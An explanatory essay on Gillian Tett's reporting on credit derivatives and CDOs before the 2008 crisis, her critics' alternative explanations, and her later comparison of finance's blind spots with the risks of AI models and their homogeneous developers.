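# Gillian Tett on finance before 2008 and the blind spots of AI development

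## Credit derivatives and the risk that went unseen before 2008

Gillian Tett is a British author and *Financial Times* columnist. She trained as a social anthropologist and wrote her Cambridge doctorate on marriage in a village in Soviet Tajikistan. In the mid-2000s she moved to the newspaper's capital markets desk, which covers the markets where companies, banks and governments borrow, and became one of very few mainstream reporters to write in detail about credit derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis. Her book *Fool's Gold* (2009) is a history of the bankers who built that market. *The Silo Effect* (2015) and *Anthro-Vision* (2021) are more broadly about why people inside an organisation or a profession miss what an outsider can see. She has since argued that a similarly small and uniform group is building artificial intelligence, with similar blind spots. To judge that comparison,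 readers need some understanding of what went wrong in finance, including how a few of the contracts work.

### Swaps, pools and tranches

A credit derivative is a contract that transfers the risk of a borrower's default from one party to another without transferring the loan itself. The basic version is the credit default swap (CDS), in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Suppose a bank holds a $10 million bond and pays 1% a year, or $100,000, for cover. If the borrower defaults and the bond is then worth half its face value, the seller of the swap owes the bank $5 million.

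This is mostly insurance, but the seller can also lose money before anyone defaults, as McDonald and Paulson (2015) explain in *AIG in Hindsight*. When traders think a default has become more likely, the price of new cover rises. A firm that sold the same cover earlier for less must then record a loss. Many contracts also require it to hand over cash as collateral, so it can run short of cash while every borrower is still paying.

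A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security whose payments come from a pool of loans, bonds or credit default swaps. Its makers divide it into slices called tranches, each of which absorbs losses only after the tranches below it are used up. Investors in the bottom tranche take the first losses and earn the most interest. The top tranche, called super-senior, is the largest, and bankers before 2008 treated it as almost free of risk.

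A hypothetical pool holds 100 loans of $10 million each, $1 billion in all, and half of each loan is lost if the borrower defaults. The bottom tranche covers the first losses, up to 3% of the pool, the middle tranche covers the next, up to 10%, and the super-senior tranche covers the rest.

| Loans that default | Loss to the pool | Bottom tranche ($30m) loses | Middle tranche ($70m) loses | Super-senior tranche ($900m) loses |
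|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30m | $30m | nothing | nothing |
| 20 | $100m | $30m | $70m | nothing |
| 30 | $150m | $30m | $70m | $50m |
| 100 | $500m | $30m | $70m | $400m |

Six defaults wipe out the bottom tranche. The super-senior tranche loses money only if more than twenty loans default, and the chance of that depends almost entirely on whether loans tend to default together. If each loan has a one in twenty chance of defaulting over the life of the deal, on average five will default and the pool will lose $25 million. If the defaults are independent, like separate throws of a die, the chance of more than twenty is about one in fifty million.

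Now the borrowers all depend on the same economy. Nineteen times in twenty, the economy holds up and four of them default, but one time in twenty it weakens and twenty-four default. The average is still five defaults, but the super-senior tranche now has a one in twenty chance of losing $20 million. If the 100 borrowers either all repaid or all defaulted, it would have the same chance of losing $400 million.

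Specialists use the word "correlation" for this tendency to cluster. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains that the technique is attractive because many tranches come out far safer than the average asset in the pool. It also shows that tranching amplifies mistakes about the underlying risk. In the invented pool, an analyst could be exactly right about the average loss and still misjudge the chance of a loss in the top tranche by a factor of more than two million.

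### Bistro

Bankers at J.P. Morgan, which had a reputation for caution, turned these ideas into a large business. *The dream machine*, Tett's March 2006 article in the *Financial Times* magazine, traces the work to a weekend gathering of about 80 of the bank's derivatives bankers at Boca Raton, Florida, in the 1990s. Afterwards one of them, Robert Reoch, found an investor who, for a fee, would compensate the bank if any one of three European bonds defaulted. Nobody on the team knew how to price such a contract, and the paperwork took another three months. Other banks were running similar experiments. J.P. Morgan's rivals told Tett that it pulled ahead because it had a bigger loan book and was hitting regulatory limits on risk, while its own bankers credited their team spirit.

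A deal in December 1997 made the business big. The team called it Bistro, for Broad Index Secured Trust Offering, and it covered $9.7 billion of loans that the bank had made to 307 companies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained how it worked in a 2009 review of *Fool's Gold* in the London Review of Books. Investors bought two tranches, worth only $700 million in total. The junior one paid 3.75 percentage points over Libor, the rate at which leading banks lent to each other, and took the first losses beyond a small reserve. The senior one paid 0.6 points over Libor, and the rating agency Moody's gave it its top grade, Aaa, which neither Italy nor Japan had when MacKenzie wrote.

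J.P. Morgan kept the loans but had passed on the first $700 million of any losses, which gave it room to lend more. International rules also made banks hold reserves of 8% against company loans, about $776 million for this portfolio, and the bank hoped to reduce that amount. Regulators would relax the requirement only if the bank dealt with the $9 billion of risk it had not sold. The bankers thought losses on that scale were so unlikely that paying investors to bear them would be a waste of money. They called this remaining risk the super-senior tranche and took it to American International Group (AIG), the largest insurer in the United States, which agreed to cover it for 0.02% a year, or $1.8 million.

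The judgement was defensible for this pool. The borrowers were mostly solid companies in many industries, and the rating agencies had long records of company defaults from which to estimate how much defaults clustered. The team soon applied the method to other banks' loans, in deals worth tens and then hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From company loans to mortgages

In 1999 the German bank Bayerische Landesbank asked J.P. Morgan to do the same for $14 billion of mortgages and other consumer debt, most of which lenders had already packaged into securities. Some of the team objected. Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of the repayments on large numbers of home loans, had hardly ever defaulted, so there was no record from which to measure correlation, and it seemed quite possible that rising unemployment would hit them all at once. Krishna Varikooty, the team's mathematician,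 worried that nobody could quantify the risk. J.P. Morgan went ahead with a very conservative version. About 95% of the assets had top ratings, and none were subprime (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The bank then did one more large deal of this kind and a few smaller ones.

Other banks went much further. *The CDO Machine*, published in 2011 by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, describes their method. Mortgage-backed securities had their own tranches, and the lower ones, rated around BBB, were hard to sell. Bankers bought these, pooled them in CDOs and divided the pool again, and the rating agencies gave most of the new tranches their highest grade. The argument was that the pool was diversified, so if one BBB security went bad, the next had only a small chance of going bad at the same time. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference that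 since nobody had wanted the BBB tranches, "we created the investor".

That investor was less careful than the ones it replaced. MacKenzie cites two industry observers, Mark Adelson and David Jacob, who noted that specialist insurers and wary buyers had previously checked the riskier mortgage tranches and charged a lot to take them on. The makers of CDOs looked at the rating and the interest rate, and they planned to pass the risk on to others.

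Pooling mortgage-backed securities in CDOs provided little real diversification. Standard & Poor's, another rating agency, used a baseline correlation of 0.3 for these securities (0 means no connection and 1 means perfect lockstep), the same figure it had first applied to companies within one industry. One specialist told MacKenzie that a baseline of 0.5 might have made many of these CDOs unprofitable to build. A former auditor told him about mistakenly checking the summary tables for one mortgage-backed security against the loan data for another and finding that they almost matched. Each security held loans from all over the country, which protected it against a slump in one city but made it nearly identical to every other security in the pool.

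Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, calculated in *Collateral Damage* that losses of about 8% on a set of subprime mortgages were enough to wipe out its BBB tranches. In early 2007 the consensus forecast was for losses of 3% to 5%. The top-rated tranches of the mortgage securities could withstand five to eight times the expected losses, but a CDO built from the BBB tranches would become worthless at 1.5 to 2.5 times those losses if the BBB tranches all failed together.

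Credit default swaps also let the CDO business grow beyond the supply of mortgage bonds. A CDO could sell a swap on a bond instead of owning it, and several CDOs could refer to the same bond. Cordell and colleagues found that $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets this way. They counted 727 mortgage-heavy CDOs between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion, with almost two-thirds of that value coming from the last two years.

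The wider market had grown even faster. When Tett wrote in March 2006, estimates put all outstanding credit derivatives at $12 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Five years earlier, the market had been a tiny niche. The $12 trillion is the face value of the debt the contracts covered, far more than their sellers could expect to lose. The credit protection that US commercial banks had bought grew just as steeply, from about $0.2 trillion in 2000 to $8 trillion at the end of 2007, according to the Federal Reserve's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2007*.

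Most bankers told Tett that all this made the system safer, because the losses from a shock would be spread thinly across many investors. She reported their case at length, but also wrote that "nobody is exactly sure where the loan risk has gone". She asked whether investors had read the fine print and what would happen to the hedge funds (lightly regulated private investment funds) rushing into the market, though the largest losses turned out to be outside hedge funds.

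### Where the losses fell

Much of the risk had stayed with the banks. Even in the riskiest mortgage CDOs, the super-senior tranche was bigger than all the others combined, and few outside investors wanted it because by 2005 it paid as little as 0.15 percentage points over Libor. Like J.P. Morgan with Bistro, many banks therefore kept the tranche, sometimes with insurance. Some also bought super-senior tranches from each other. MacKenzie explains that these were attractive because a leading bank could borrow at about Libor, buy an asset that seemed safer than Aaa, and keep the difference. On $1 billion the difference came to $1.5 million a year, so a trader who wanted a large bonus had to buy huge amounts.

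Around the end of 2005, AIG decided to stop insuring new deals of this kind. Its withdrawal could have ended the boom, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the securities firms instead began to carry more of the risk of their own deals. As the mortgage market weakened, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS in particular had to keep more and more super-senior tranches, with little or no capital set aside against them.

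Outsiders could not see how much these banks held. In follow-up questions, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) asked Citigroup's former chairman, Robert Rubin, to explain the gap between the $13 billion of subprime exposure that the bank had announced on 15 October 2007 and another figure of $55 billion. It also asked how Citigroup had carried its super-senior tranches at full face value for so long. Merrill Lynch had $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities that it had not disclosed to investors. HousingWire reported from the Commission's documents that the amount "startled" Merrill's chief executive.

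Cordell and colleagues estimated eventual write-downs of $420 billion, or 65%, on the $641 billion of mortgage-heavy CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the heaviest losses fell on the big arrangers of CDOs, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on the firms that had guaranteed them, such as AIG. J.P. Morgan, which had largely stayed out of mortgage CDOs, avoided losses on that scale.

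AIG is the extreme case. At the end of 2007 it had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt, according to McDonald and Paulson's account of its filings. The swaps on $379 billion of company loans and prime mortgages, sold mainly to European banks seeking relief from capital rules, lost about 0.1% of that amount. Nearly all the losses came from $78 billion of swaps on CDOs of mixed assets, many of them mortgages. AIG recorded losses of $11.5 billion on its swaps in 2007 and $28.6 billion in 2008.

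Those losses became an emergency because AIG had to post collateral. Many of its contracts required it to hand over cash only once the insured assets had fallen by a set percentage, and that threshold often depended on AIG's credit rating. For Goldman Sachs, which had $17 billion of cover, the threshold was 4% as long as AIG was rated in the AA range. On 15 September 2008 all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG below that range. Collateral demands on the CDO swaps rose to $32 billion, from $23.4 billion three days earlier, and AIG was $12.4 billion short.

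AIG's swaps exposed it to the housing market, and so did a separate business in another part of the company. Its life insurance companies had been lending out their bonds for cash, and AIG had put about 65% of that cash into assets sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. When the borrowers of the bonds asked for their money back, AIG could not sell those assets at an acceptable price. It lost about $21 billion this way in 2008, and McDonald and Paulson argue that this mattered about as much as the swaps.

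The government began supporting AIG on 16 September, and the support available eventually reached $182.3 billion. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent money to a new company that bought the CDOs from AIG's customers, who agreed in return to cancel their swaps. McDonald and Paulson followed the securities until October 2014 and found that some had suffered permanent write-downs, although AIG's executives had maintained that the assets were sound and that only their market price had fallen.

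Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with large mortgage losses of its own, had failed the day before the rescue. Credit markets then seized up. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the panic arose partly because the big institutions had a tangle of obligations to one another and partly because nobody could see what was on their balance sheets.

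## Why insiders missed the danger, according to Tett and her critics

Tett set out her explanation most fully in *Silos and silences*, an essay in the Banque de France's *Financial Stability Review* (2010). She accepted that greed, lax regulation and lobbying played some part. She added that the way banks were organised hid the risk from the people inside them, while jargon and a shared sense of what was interesting kept almost everyone else from looking at it.

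### The conference in Nice

In 2004 Tett was working on Lex, the *Financial Times* column that comments on company and market news, when her editors asked her for a memo on what it should cover. She imagined how a Martian or an anthropologist would map where banks were most active, and compared that map with newspaper coverage. The mainstream press covered share prices in detail but hardly mentioned debt and derivatives, which were growing faster and bringing in large profits. She and her colleagues began to compare finance to an iceberg, with debt and derivatives below the surface.

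Tett moved to the capital markets desk in early 2005. In *Gillian Tett Interview* (2024), a filmed conversation with the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane, she recalls thinking this was a terrible career move. One of her first trips was to a conference in Nice for bankers who turned loans into securities. She understood little of what was said, so she watched the conference as she had once watched weddings in Tajikistan. A Tajik wedding brought scattered people together, renewed their ties and restated a common view of the world. She thought the slide presentations and corridor chat did the same for the bankers.

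The bankers also had a founding story, which Tett retells in Cultural Anthropology's *An Anthropologist on Wall Street*. In this story, banks once kept their loans and failed together when a property market collapsed. Then bankers learned to spread the risk, and the system became safer. In the first couple of days, Tett heard almost no mention of the borrowers.

Anthropologists treat such an omission as evidence, and this one had practical consequences. MacKenzie's London Review of Books article describes small web businesses that charged one or two thousand dollars to add people with poor credit to the card account of someone with a perfect record, which raised their credit scores within a month or two. Rating agencies relied on those scores in their mortgage models, and an analyst who thought only about the numbers had no reason to ask whether borrowers had learned to manipulate them.

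Tett's account of Nice has changed somewhat over time. In a March 2006 magazine article, she called the conference a ritual but mentioned neither Tajik weddings nor the missing borrowers. She also described a panel, mostly former J.P. Morgan bankers, debating whether investors "really understand the full ramifications of CDO risk". Their answer seemed to be "not always". The people who had built the market were thus openly discussing at least some of the danger.

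### Silos

Tett uses the word "silo" for a group, or a mental category, so closed off that its members do not see what lies outside it. She found silos throughout finance. Inside a bank, desks competed for resources and shared information with their bosses more than with each other, and the most profitable desk could dismiss the risk department's concerns. Banks also kept their trades secret from rivals, so no CDO desk could tell how many others had bought protection from AIG. In Britain, economists at the Bank of England studied the whole economy while a separate regulator examined banks one at a time, and hardly anyone asked how the boom in CDOs was affecting the supply of credit.

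Her main case is UBS. "When gnomes go blind", a chapter of *The Silo Effect*, describes how regulators were surprised to learn that the bank had built up $50 billion of subprime mortgages, on which it lost almost $19 billion. *Gillian Tett, if you find yourself in a silo* (2015), a hostile blog post, quotes her as saying that UBS's bankers had "collectively fooled themselves". In *Gillian Tett on the real cause of the crash*, an interview from the same year, she told Merryn Somerset Webb that the managers thought their risky assets were in hedge funds and in loans to heavily indebted companies. The offices in London, New York and Zurich did not know what the others were doing. Peter Kurer, a board member, told the *Financial Times* that most of the board had not heard the word "super-senior" before the summer of 2007. The bank's risk staff had said super-senior assets were as safe as US government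 bonds.

UBS's own inquiry partly supports her. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* lists the three businesses where most of the losses arose: an in-house investment fund, the CDO desk, and a portfolio run by the foreign exchange and cash trading unit. These separate parts of the bank had all bet on the same housing market. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) confirmed the causes that UBS identified.

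Some of those causes have little to do with silos. According to CNNMoney's *How UBS came undone* (2008), UBS set no overall limit on the assets it stored while assembling CDOs, and it bought almost $21 billion of CDOs on the open market while several rivals were pulling back. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, adds that the investment bank put profit ahead of avoiding risk and its senior managers failed to demand risk assessments. AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008) says that the pay structure invited risky deals and that a risk control team did not sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk even as its subprime holdings grew. Because that team's job was to watch the desk, poor communication between departments cannot be the whole explanation.

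### Jargon and social silence

Tett told Macfarlane that bankers were like medieval priests who spoke "financial Latin". The public could not follow them, but loans were cheap and Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, had given his approval. The jargon also held the bankers together. Many of them had worked together, and they told her that nobody else in their own banks understood them. Few journalists knew enough mathematics to follow, and newspapers could not afford to hire people who did.

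A determined reporter could learn the language, as Tett did. To explain why so few tried, she turned to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He argued that an elite keeps its position partly by shaping what a society talks about, and that the subjects nobody raises matter most, because nobody has to defend an arrangement that is never discussed. "The most successful ideological effects are those which have no need of words," he wrote. Tett calls this social silence. People may avoid a subject because it is taboo, or simply because they find it dull or too technical.

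Tett's chief example is the press. Editors wanted events, firm facts, colourful people and quotes from named sources, and the stock market supplied all of them. Debt markets changed gradually, their figures were patchy, and the people who worked in them rarely spoke on the record. Her Banque de France essay reports a search of Factiva, a news database, covering 116 million articles from January 2000 to July 2007. Fewer than 200 mentioned the SIV, or structured investment vehicle, a type of fund that banks set up to buy long-term securities with short-term borrowing. All of those articles were in specialist publications, as were almost all of the 1,710 mentions of CDOs. Banks encouraged this neglect by restricting reporters' access to staff, and most had an interest in keeping prices obscure because it protected their profit margins.

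Tett thinks a similar silence existed among the bankers. They said they were spreading risk, but their methods made that risk very hard to trace. They also praised free markets while selling products that were too complicated to trade often, so banks had to estimate their value with models. Few bankers remarked on either contradiction. The International Monetary Fund endorsed the idea of risk-spreading in April 2006. Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, questioned it in public, as did a few independent consultants.

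### What she warned of, and what she missed

Tett told Macfarlane that by late 2005 she expected a crisis and worried that it would happen during her maternity leave. When she came back in 2006 and no crisis had come, she thought for about two months that she had been wrong, then changed her mind again and wrote a series of warnings.

Tett's March 2006 article was more guarded than that. She asked whether losses might set off a chain reaction but did not predict one, and she ended by wondering where the next big financial idea would come from. The article does not mention subprime mortgages, super-senior tranches or how much of the risk banks had kept themselves.

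By January 2007 she was much more direct. She had written a column arguing that structured finance, the business of packaging loans into tranches, was adding hidden borrowing to the credit markets. A week later, in *The unease bubbling in today's brave new financial world*, she published some of the replies. One came from a self-described senior banker with 20 years in the business, who worked through an example:

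- A hedge fund borrows enough to hold €2 of assets for every €1 its investors put in.
- Those investors are themselves funds, which hold €3 of assets for every €1 of their own money.
- The hedge fund buys a risky CDO tranche in which every €1 carries the risk of €9 of debt.

Multiplied together, these ratios give leverage of 54 to 1. Each €1 million of CDO bonds was funded with less than €20,000 of anyone's own money, so a 2% fall in the bonds' price would wipe that money out.

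Tett had identified the excessive borrowing and the lack of information, and she reported an analyst's complaint that the whole market depended on three rating agencies with a conflict of interest. But she focused mainly on hedge funds and other investors, and the column does not mention the huge positions at UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch. Macfarlane had read on Wikipedia that nobody could find Tett's early warnings, but this column is one.

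Bankers were divided over Tett's warnings. At Nice, the man in the next seat had complained that journalists "keep writing that crap about derivatives blowing up the world". Others accused her of scaremongering, as the reviewer Martha Macintyre recounts in *First, learn the language* (2021), and Tett says the attacks sometimes frightened her. A J.P. Morgan analyst wrote to explain politely that CDOs had helped calm markets for a decade. But most of the emails she described in January 2007 came from insiders who shared her fears and would not say so publicly. The financial blogger Felix Salmon (2007) called her the best-informed journalist on derivatives in the mainstream financial press, though "prone to bearishness".

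### Two groups of specialists

The best evidence for something like silos comes from MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011). He used 87 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis, to find out how specialists valued these securities.

People who dealt in mortgage-backed securities had learned to worry about early repayment. American homeowners could usually pay off a fixed-rate loan without penalty, so when interest rates fell they refinanced, and investors got their money back just when it would earn less elsewhere. Government-backed agencies covered defaults on most of the early securities, so investors had little reason to study default. CDO specialists came from company debt and did study default, above all whether defaults would cluster.

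When banks began building CDOs out of mortgage-backed securities, all three big rating agencies split the work between two groups. The mortgage group rated the securities. The CDO group accepted those ratings and ran the pool through models designed for company debt. Those models allowed for defaults to cluster, but the agencies assumed a correlation similar to the one they used for companies and did not develop a new method for mortgages. MacKenzie calls the mortgage CDO an "epistemic orphan", meaning that it was marginal to both fields. He found about a dozen textbooks and hundreds of technical papers on modelling correlation in company CDOs, but no textbook and only three papers on modelling it in mortgage CDOs. The same two researchers wrote all three papers, which date from 2007 or 2008.

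He also shows why the gap lasted. Rating in two stages let banks buy securities with modest ratings and high interest, and repackage them into tranches with better ratings. Investors accepted lower interest on those tranches, and the banks kept most of the difference. Tett argues that silos stop people from seeing a danger, but in MacKenzie's account banks also profited from the division between specialists, so they had a reason to repackage as many securities as they could.

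One trade at Morgan Stanley suggests how completely insiders could miss the danger. In 2006 a group of its traders correctly expected subprime mortgages to go bad, and bought $2 billion of credit default swaps on BBB mortgage securities. To cover the expensive regular fees, they took on at least $16 billion of super-senior CDO risk, which paid a small income and seemed safe. But those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB securities, so if the first bet succeeded on a large scale, the second was likely to fail. The bank lost $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks a trader who worked on company CDOs in another section of the bank would have spotted the problem immediately.

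Goldman Sachs sold or hedged its mortgage positions months before the crisis. Several interviewees told MacKenzie that authority there was less top-down than at most big banks, which might have helped people combine what the two groups knew. He could not get the access needed to test this.

### Paid to carry on

A rival explanation is that many people knew enough, but their pay gave them reason to continue. The finance blog Naked Capitalism read Tett's column this way in a post on 27 January 2007, which it republished as *Summer Rerun The Rising Tide of Liquidity Part 3* (2010). The post argued that self-interest can keep a bubble going for a long time because anyone who pulls out early falls behind competitors who stay in. The column supports this, as the senior banker wrote that experienced colleagues privately admitted there was a bubble and hoped it would last "until after the next bonus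 round".

MacKenzie describes one such incentive in detail. UBS traders bought super-senior tranches that paid about 0.25 percentage points over Libor. They spent roughly 0.15 points on insurance and 0.05 on the use of the bank's capital, and kept the remaining 0.05. On $15 billion that came to only $7.5 million a year, but because the position counted as fully insured, the bank recorded several years of expected profit on the first day. A risk manager at another bank told MacKenzie that traders bought protection "they knew was worthless but that they know they will never need", meaning that they trusted the tranche but not the insurer.

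In another case, investors deliberately disregarded the danger. A rating agency employee told them that a complex product with a top rating from a different agency deserved only BBB. They agreed but were still glad of the top rating, because it reduced the capital they had to hold.

Tett does not deny any of this. In 2010 she wrote that few of the people making money from complex credit had "any incentive to rock the boat". But by 2015 she was telling Somerset Webb that the root cause was fragmentation and tribalism rather than greed, although the subtitle of the British edition of *Fool's Gold* blames "unrestrained greed". She reasons that the bankers she knew were bright and mostly decent, and that greed is human nature. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks bankers were unusually wicked, but a weaker one to the incentives account, because rules about bonuses and about when to record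 a profit vary from bank to bank and can change.

MacKenzie's reply is stronger, at least for the rating agencies. He found no clear evidence that they recognised the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the fees. Using an existing model was convenient, and developing a new one would have taken a lot of work. He admits that it is very difficult to measure how much of the agencies' behaviour was calculation and how much was habit.

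### Borrowing, regulation and bad loans

In his June 2009 review, *The Tragedy of Getting What You Want*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi strongly recommends *Fool's Gold* but thinks Tett sympathises with her J.P. Morgan sources. In his less sympathetic account, banks had traditionally gathered private information about the companies they lent to. Once a bank could sell the risk of a loan, it had less reason to collect that information, and the buyers had almost none of it. The industry then lobbied successfully to keep the new contracts unregulated and off public exchanges, where customers could have compared prices. If he is right, some of the silence Tett describes was created deliberately.

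In the London Review of Books, MacKenzie considered and rejected the charge that Tett, an anthropologist, had "gone native". He had met many of the same bankers, and he pointed out that J.P. Morgan's caution about mortgages really had saved it from the losses its rivals suffered. But the Columbia Journalism Review's *Where Credit Is Due* (2009) describes the book as viewing the crisis "through the prism of a single company". Because J.P. Morgan's team had noticed the correlation problem, its story is a poor guide to why other banks missed it. The UBS chapter in *The Silo Effect* fills some of that gap.

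Shalizi also doubts that the new instruments mattered much. Banks had borrowed thirty times their own capital or more, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of their assets would wipe out that capital. Competition pushed them to borrow this heavily. Aggressive banks reported higher returns, and a careful bank could not easily prove that it was being prudent rather than timid. He infers from Tett's evidence that J.P. Morgan's shareholders would probably have forced it to join in if the boom had lasted a little longer. A bank's managers could therefore understand the danger and still take part.

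Capital rules added to the pressure by letting banks hold much less in reserve against anything with a high rating. Some failures did not require complicated products. MacKenzie notes that Lehman Brothers and the British bank HBOS got into trouble mainly through reckless lending, particularly on commercial property.

Tett agrees with much of this. In her Banque de France essay, she writes that it would be "quite wrong" to blame the disaster entirely on financial innovation, and lists loose monetary policy, poor regulation and an ordinary credit cycle among the causes. But she claims that complexity and secrecy let the borrowing go so far for so long.

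### Unseen, or seen and ignored?

Whether insiders missed the danger depends on which risk and which insiders are meant. Mortgage specialists knew about the bad loans. MacKenzie consulted reports from their conferences in 2006 and early 2007 and found widespread awareness of fraud. Many credit traders knew about the borrowing and the rating agencies' conflicts of interest. A few investors bet on a collapse, and one of them, John Paulson, made $15 billion for his hedge fund in 2007.

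Far fewer people seem to have realised that the bad loans threatened the safest-looking tranches at the biggest banks. To see that, someone had to know both how poor the mortgages were and how much the CDO ratings depended on low correlation. The specialists in company CDOs whom MacKenzie interviewed before the crisis were worried, but about a much smaller and more exotic product. MacKenzie, who cites Tett on the point, cannot rule out that some people understood the danger and kept quiet, which would be a deliberate form of the silence Bourdieu described.

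How far Tett's explanation applies outside banking depends on which kind of failure mattered more. Where people could not see the risk, her remedies make sense: more outsiders asking questions, staff who move between departments, and published data. In 2009, the European Central Bank and the Banque de France released figures that showed dealers insuring one another. Tett argues that similar figures might have exposed the build-up of risk at AIG if they had been available five years earlier. But better information alone would have done little about people who saw the risk and carried on because they were paid to or feared falling behind their rivals. Someone would also have had to change the incentives or have the power to stop them.

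## What Tett has said about AI

Tett's early remarks on AI were part of her case for anthropology, her own discipline. In *Anthro-Vision*, published in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, she argued that artificial intelligence needs "anthropology intelligence" beside it, meaning the study of culture and context. She gives her reasons in *Introducing the Other "AI"* (2021), an excerpt in the magazine Sapiens. Economic forecasts, opinion polls and financial models had all gone wrong in recent years. Tett thought these tools had uses, but that people relied on them as if a single set of measurements could capture the world, which works only while the future resembles the past. She compared this to walking through a dark wood with your eyes on a compass, when you may walk into a tree even though you know exactly where you are heading.

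In an interview with Thought Economics about the book, she applied the argument to AI. She expected the technology to bring many benefits, but said that AI tools find correlations in large data sets, and a correlation does not show what causes what. The credit scores that Americans learned to manipulate before 2008 illustrate the problem, although Tett does not use that example here. In the book excerpt and the interview, she mentions 2008 only as an event that anthropology helped her to foresee or cover.

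She came closer to comparing the two industries in February 2022. In *Tribal knowledge*, an interview for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, Belton (2022) reports that the leaders of the big technology companies reminded her of the financiers of the 2000s. They believed their innovations were very profitable and could only do good, and they discussed them in "tech-speak" that shut everyone else out. The comparison is in Belton's words, but he quotes Tett as saying people are most dangerous when they "half-believe what they're saying".

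This closely matches what she noticed among the bankers in Nice. But the interview is about big technology companies in general and never mentions AI. The danger it describes is a "techlash", or public backlash, which is very different from a hidden loss that ruins a bank.

Tett also proposed a remedy that used the anthropologists Facebook, Amazon, Uber and Google's parent company already employed. The companies had them working out what customers were thinking, which she considered the wrong job. She wanted them to "flip the lens" and study how tribal the chief executives were.

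### Three dangers inside finance

Tett first warned about AI in detail in April 2023, in a column that The Irish Times reprinted. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had found that ChatGPT was better than other popular automated methods at classifying the Federal Reserve's statements, which traders study for hints about interest rates. Tett considered what might go wrong if much of the market came to rely on such tools.

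She drew on *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), which Gary Gensler wrote with his research assistant, Lily Bailey, while he was a professor at MIT. By 2023 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. In deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, a program adjusts a huge number of internal settings until its predictions fit the examples in its training data.

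Tett lists three dangers: opacity, concentration, and regulatory gaps. According to a summary by Universität Hamburg (2021), the paper gives a slightly different list of the main channels of risk: uniform models, connections between institutions, and regulatory gaps.

Opacity means nobody can fully explain why a model makes a particular prediction. Tett wrote that AI tools are mysterious to everyone except their creators, but Gensler and Bailey were more pessimistic. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes their remark that if the predictions were explainable, "they wouldn't be used in the first place". Firms want these models because they find patterns that people cannot, so a bank may not know when its model will fail.

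Testing the model on past data helps only if the data includes bad times. Gensler and Bailey pointed out that records such as internet use and smartphone locations do not yet cover a full financial cycle. J.P. Morgan's team had a similar problem with mortgage-backed securities in 1999.

Concentration risk is the danger that arises when many institutions depend on the same few firms or models. Tett expected two or so American companies to dominate generative AI, with a rival or two in China, and many services to run on their models. A fault in one of those models could then spread to all the services built on it. Even without a fault, programs trained on the same data to meet the same targets will tend to act alike, which is known as herding. If they all respond to a falling price by selling, the price falls further and they sell again.

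Suppose twenty lenders each use a model that has a one in twenty chance of badly underestimating risk in a given year. On average, one lender a year will underestimate it. The chance that ten or more do so in the same year is roughly one in 90 million if the models are independent, but one in twenty if all the lenders use the same model. The tranches of a CDO are exposed in the same way when its borrowers all default together.

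Using different suppliers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, 2025) evaluated more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

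Tett wrote that financial regulators seemed ill-equipped to understand AI, or even to know which of them should monitor it. In *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, Vereckey describes the argument that lightly regulated start-ups are likely to adopt deep learning faster than big banks, so some business may move to where supervision is weakest. Axios explains that tight controls on what models may do could also make herding worse, by pushing firms towards similar models from a few large, respectable suppliers.

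Gensler and Bailey did compare these dangers with 2008. Vereckey notes that they cited the industry's heavy reliance on Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch to assess CDOs. The comparison is apt because the agencies' assumptions about correlation affected hundreds of deals at once. Tett had reported a complaint about this dependence in January 2007, but she did not mention it in her 2023 column. Her examples there were "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes, and the recent collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which she thought technology had made worse by intensifying herding.

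The paper is a theoretical argument about a technology that finance had only begun to adopt. Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* quotes its cautious wording, "we hypothesize", though Gensler told Tett in 2023 that the dangers were growing. Other researchers have since developed the theory. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) add speed and excessive trust to the features of AI that could destabilise finance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what happens when many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, run on one underlying model. In their mathematical analysis, keeping groups of agents apart can limit how far a failure spreads, but some risk to the whole system remains as long as the agents share the exposure, unless someone prevents the initial failure. This work explains how an AI-driven crisis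 could happen, which is easier than estimating how likely one is.

### The people who build it

Tett made her most direct comparison between AI developers and bankers in a lecture, "Why AI needs another AI", at Newnham College, Cambridge, on 8 May 2024. According to the college's summary, *The Margaret Anstee Centre Annual Lecture 2024*, she was concerned that a small and homogeneous group of people in the technology sector was developing new technologies. The summary describes this as the same issue that had done so much damage in finance. The wording is the college's, and the summary does not mention what such a group might fail to notice.

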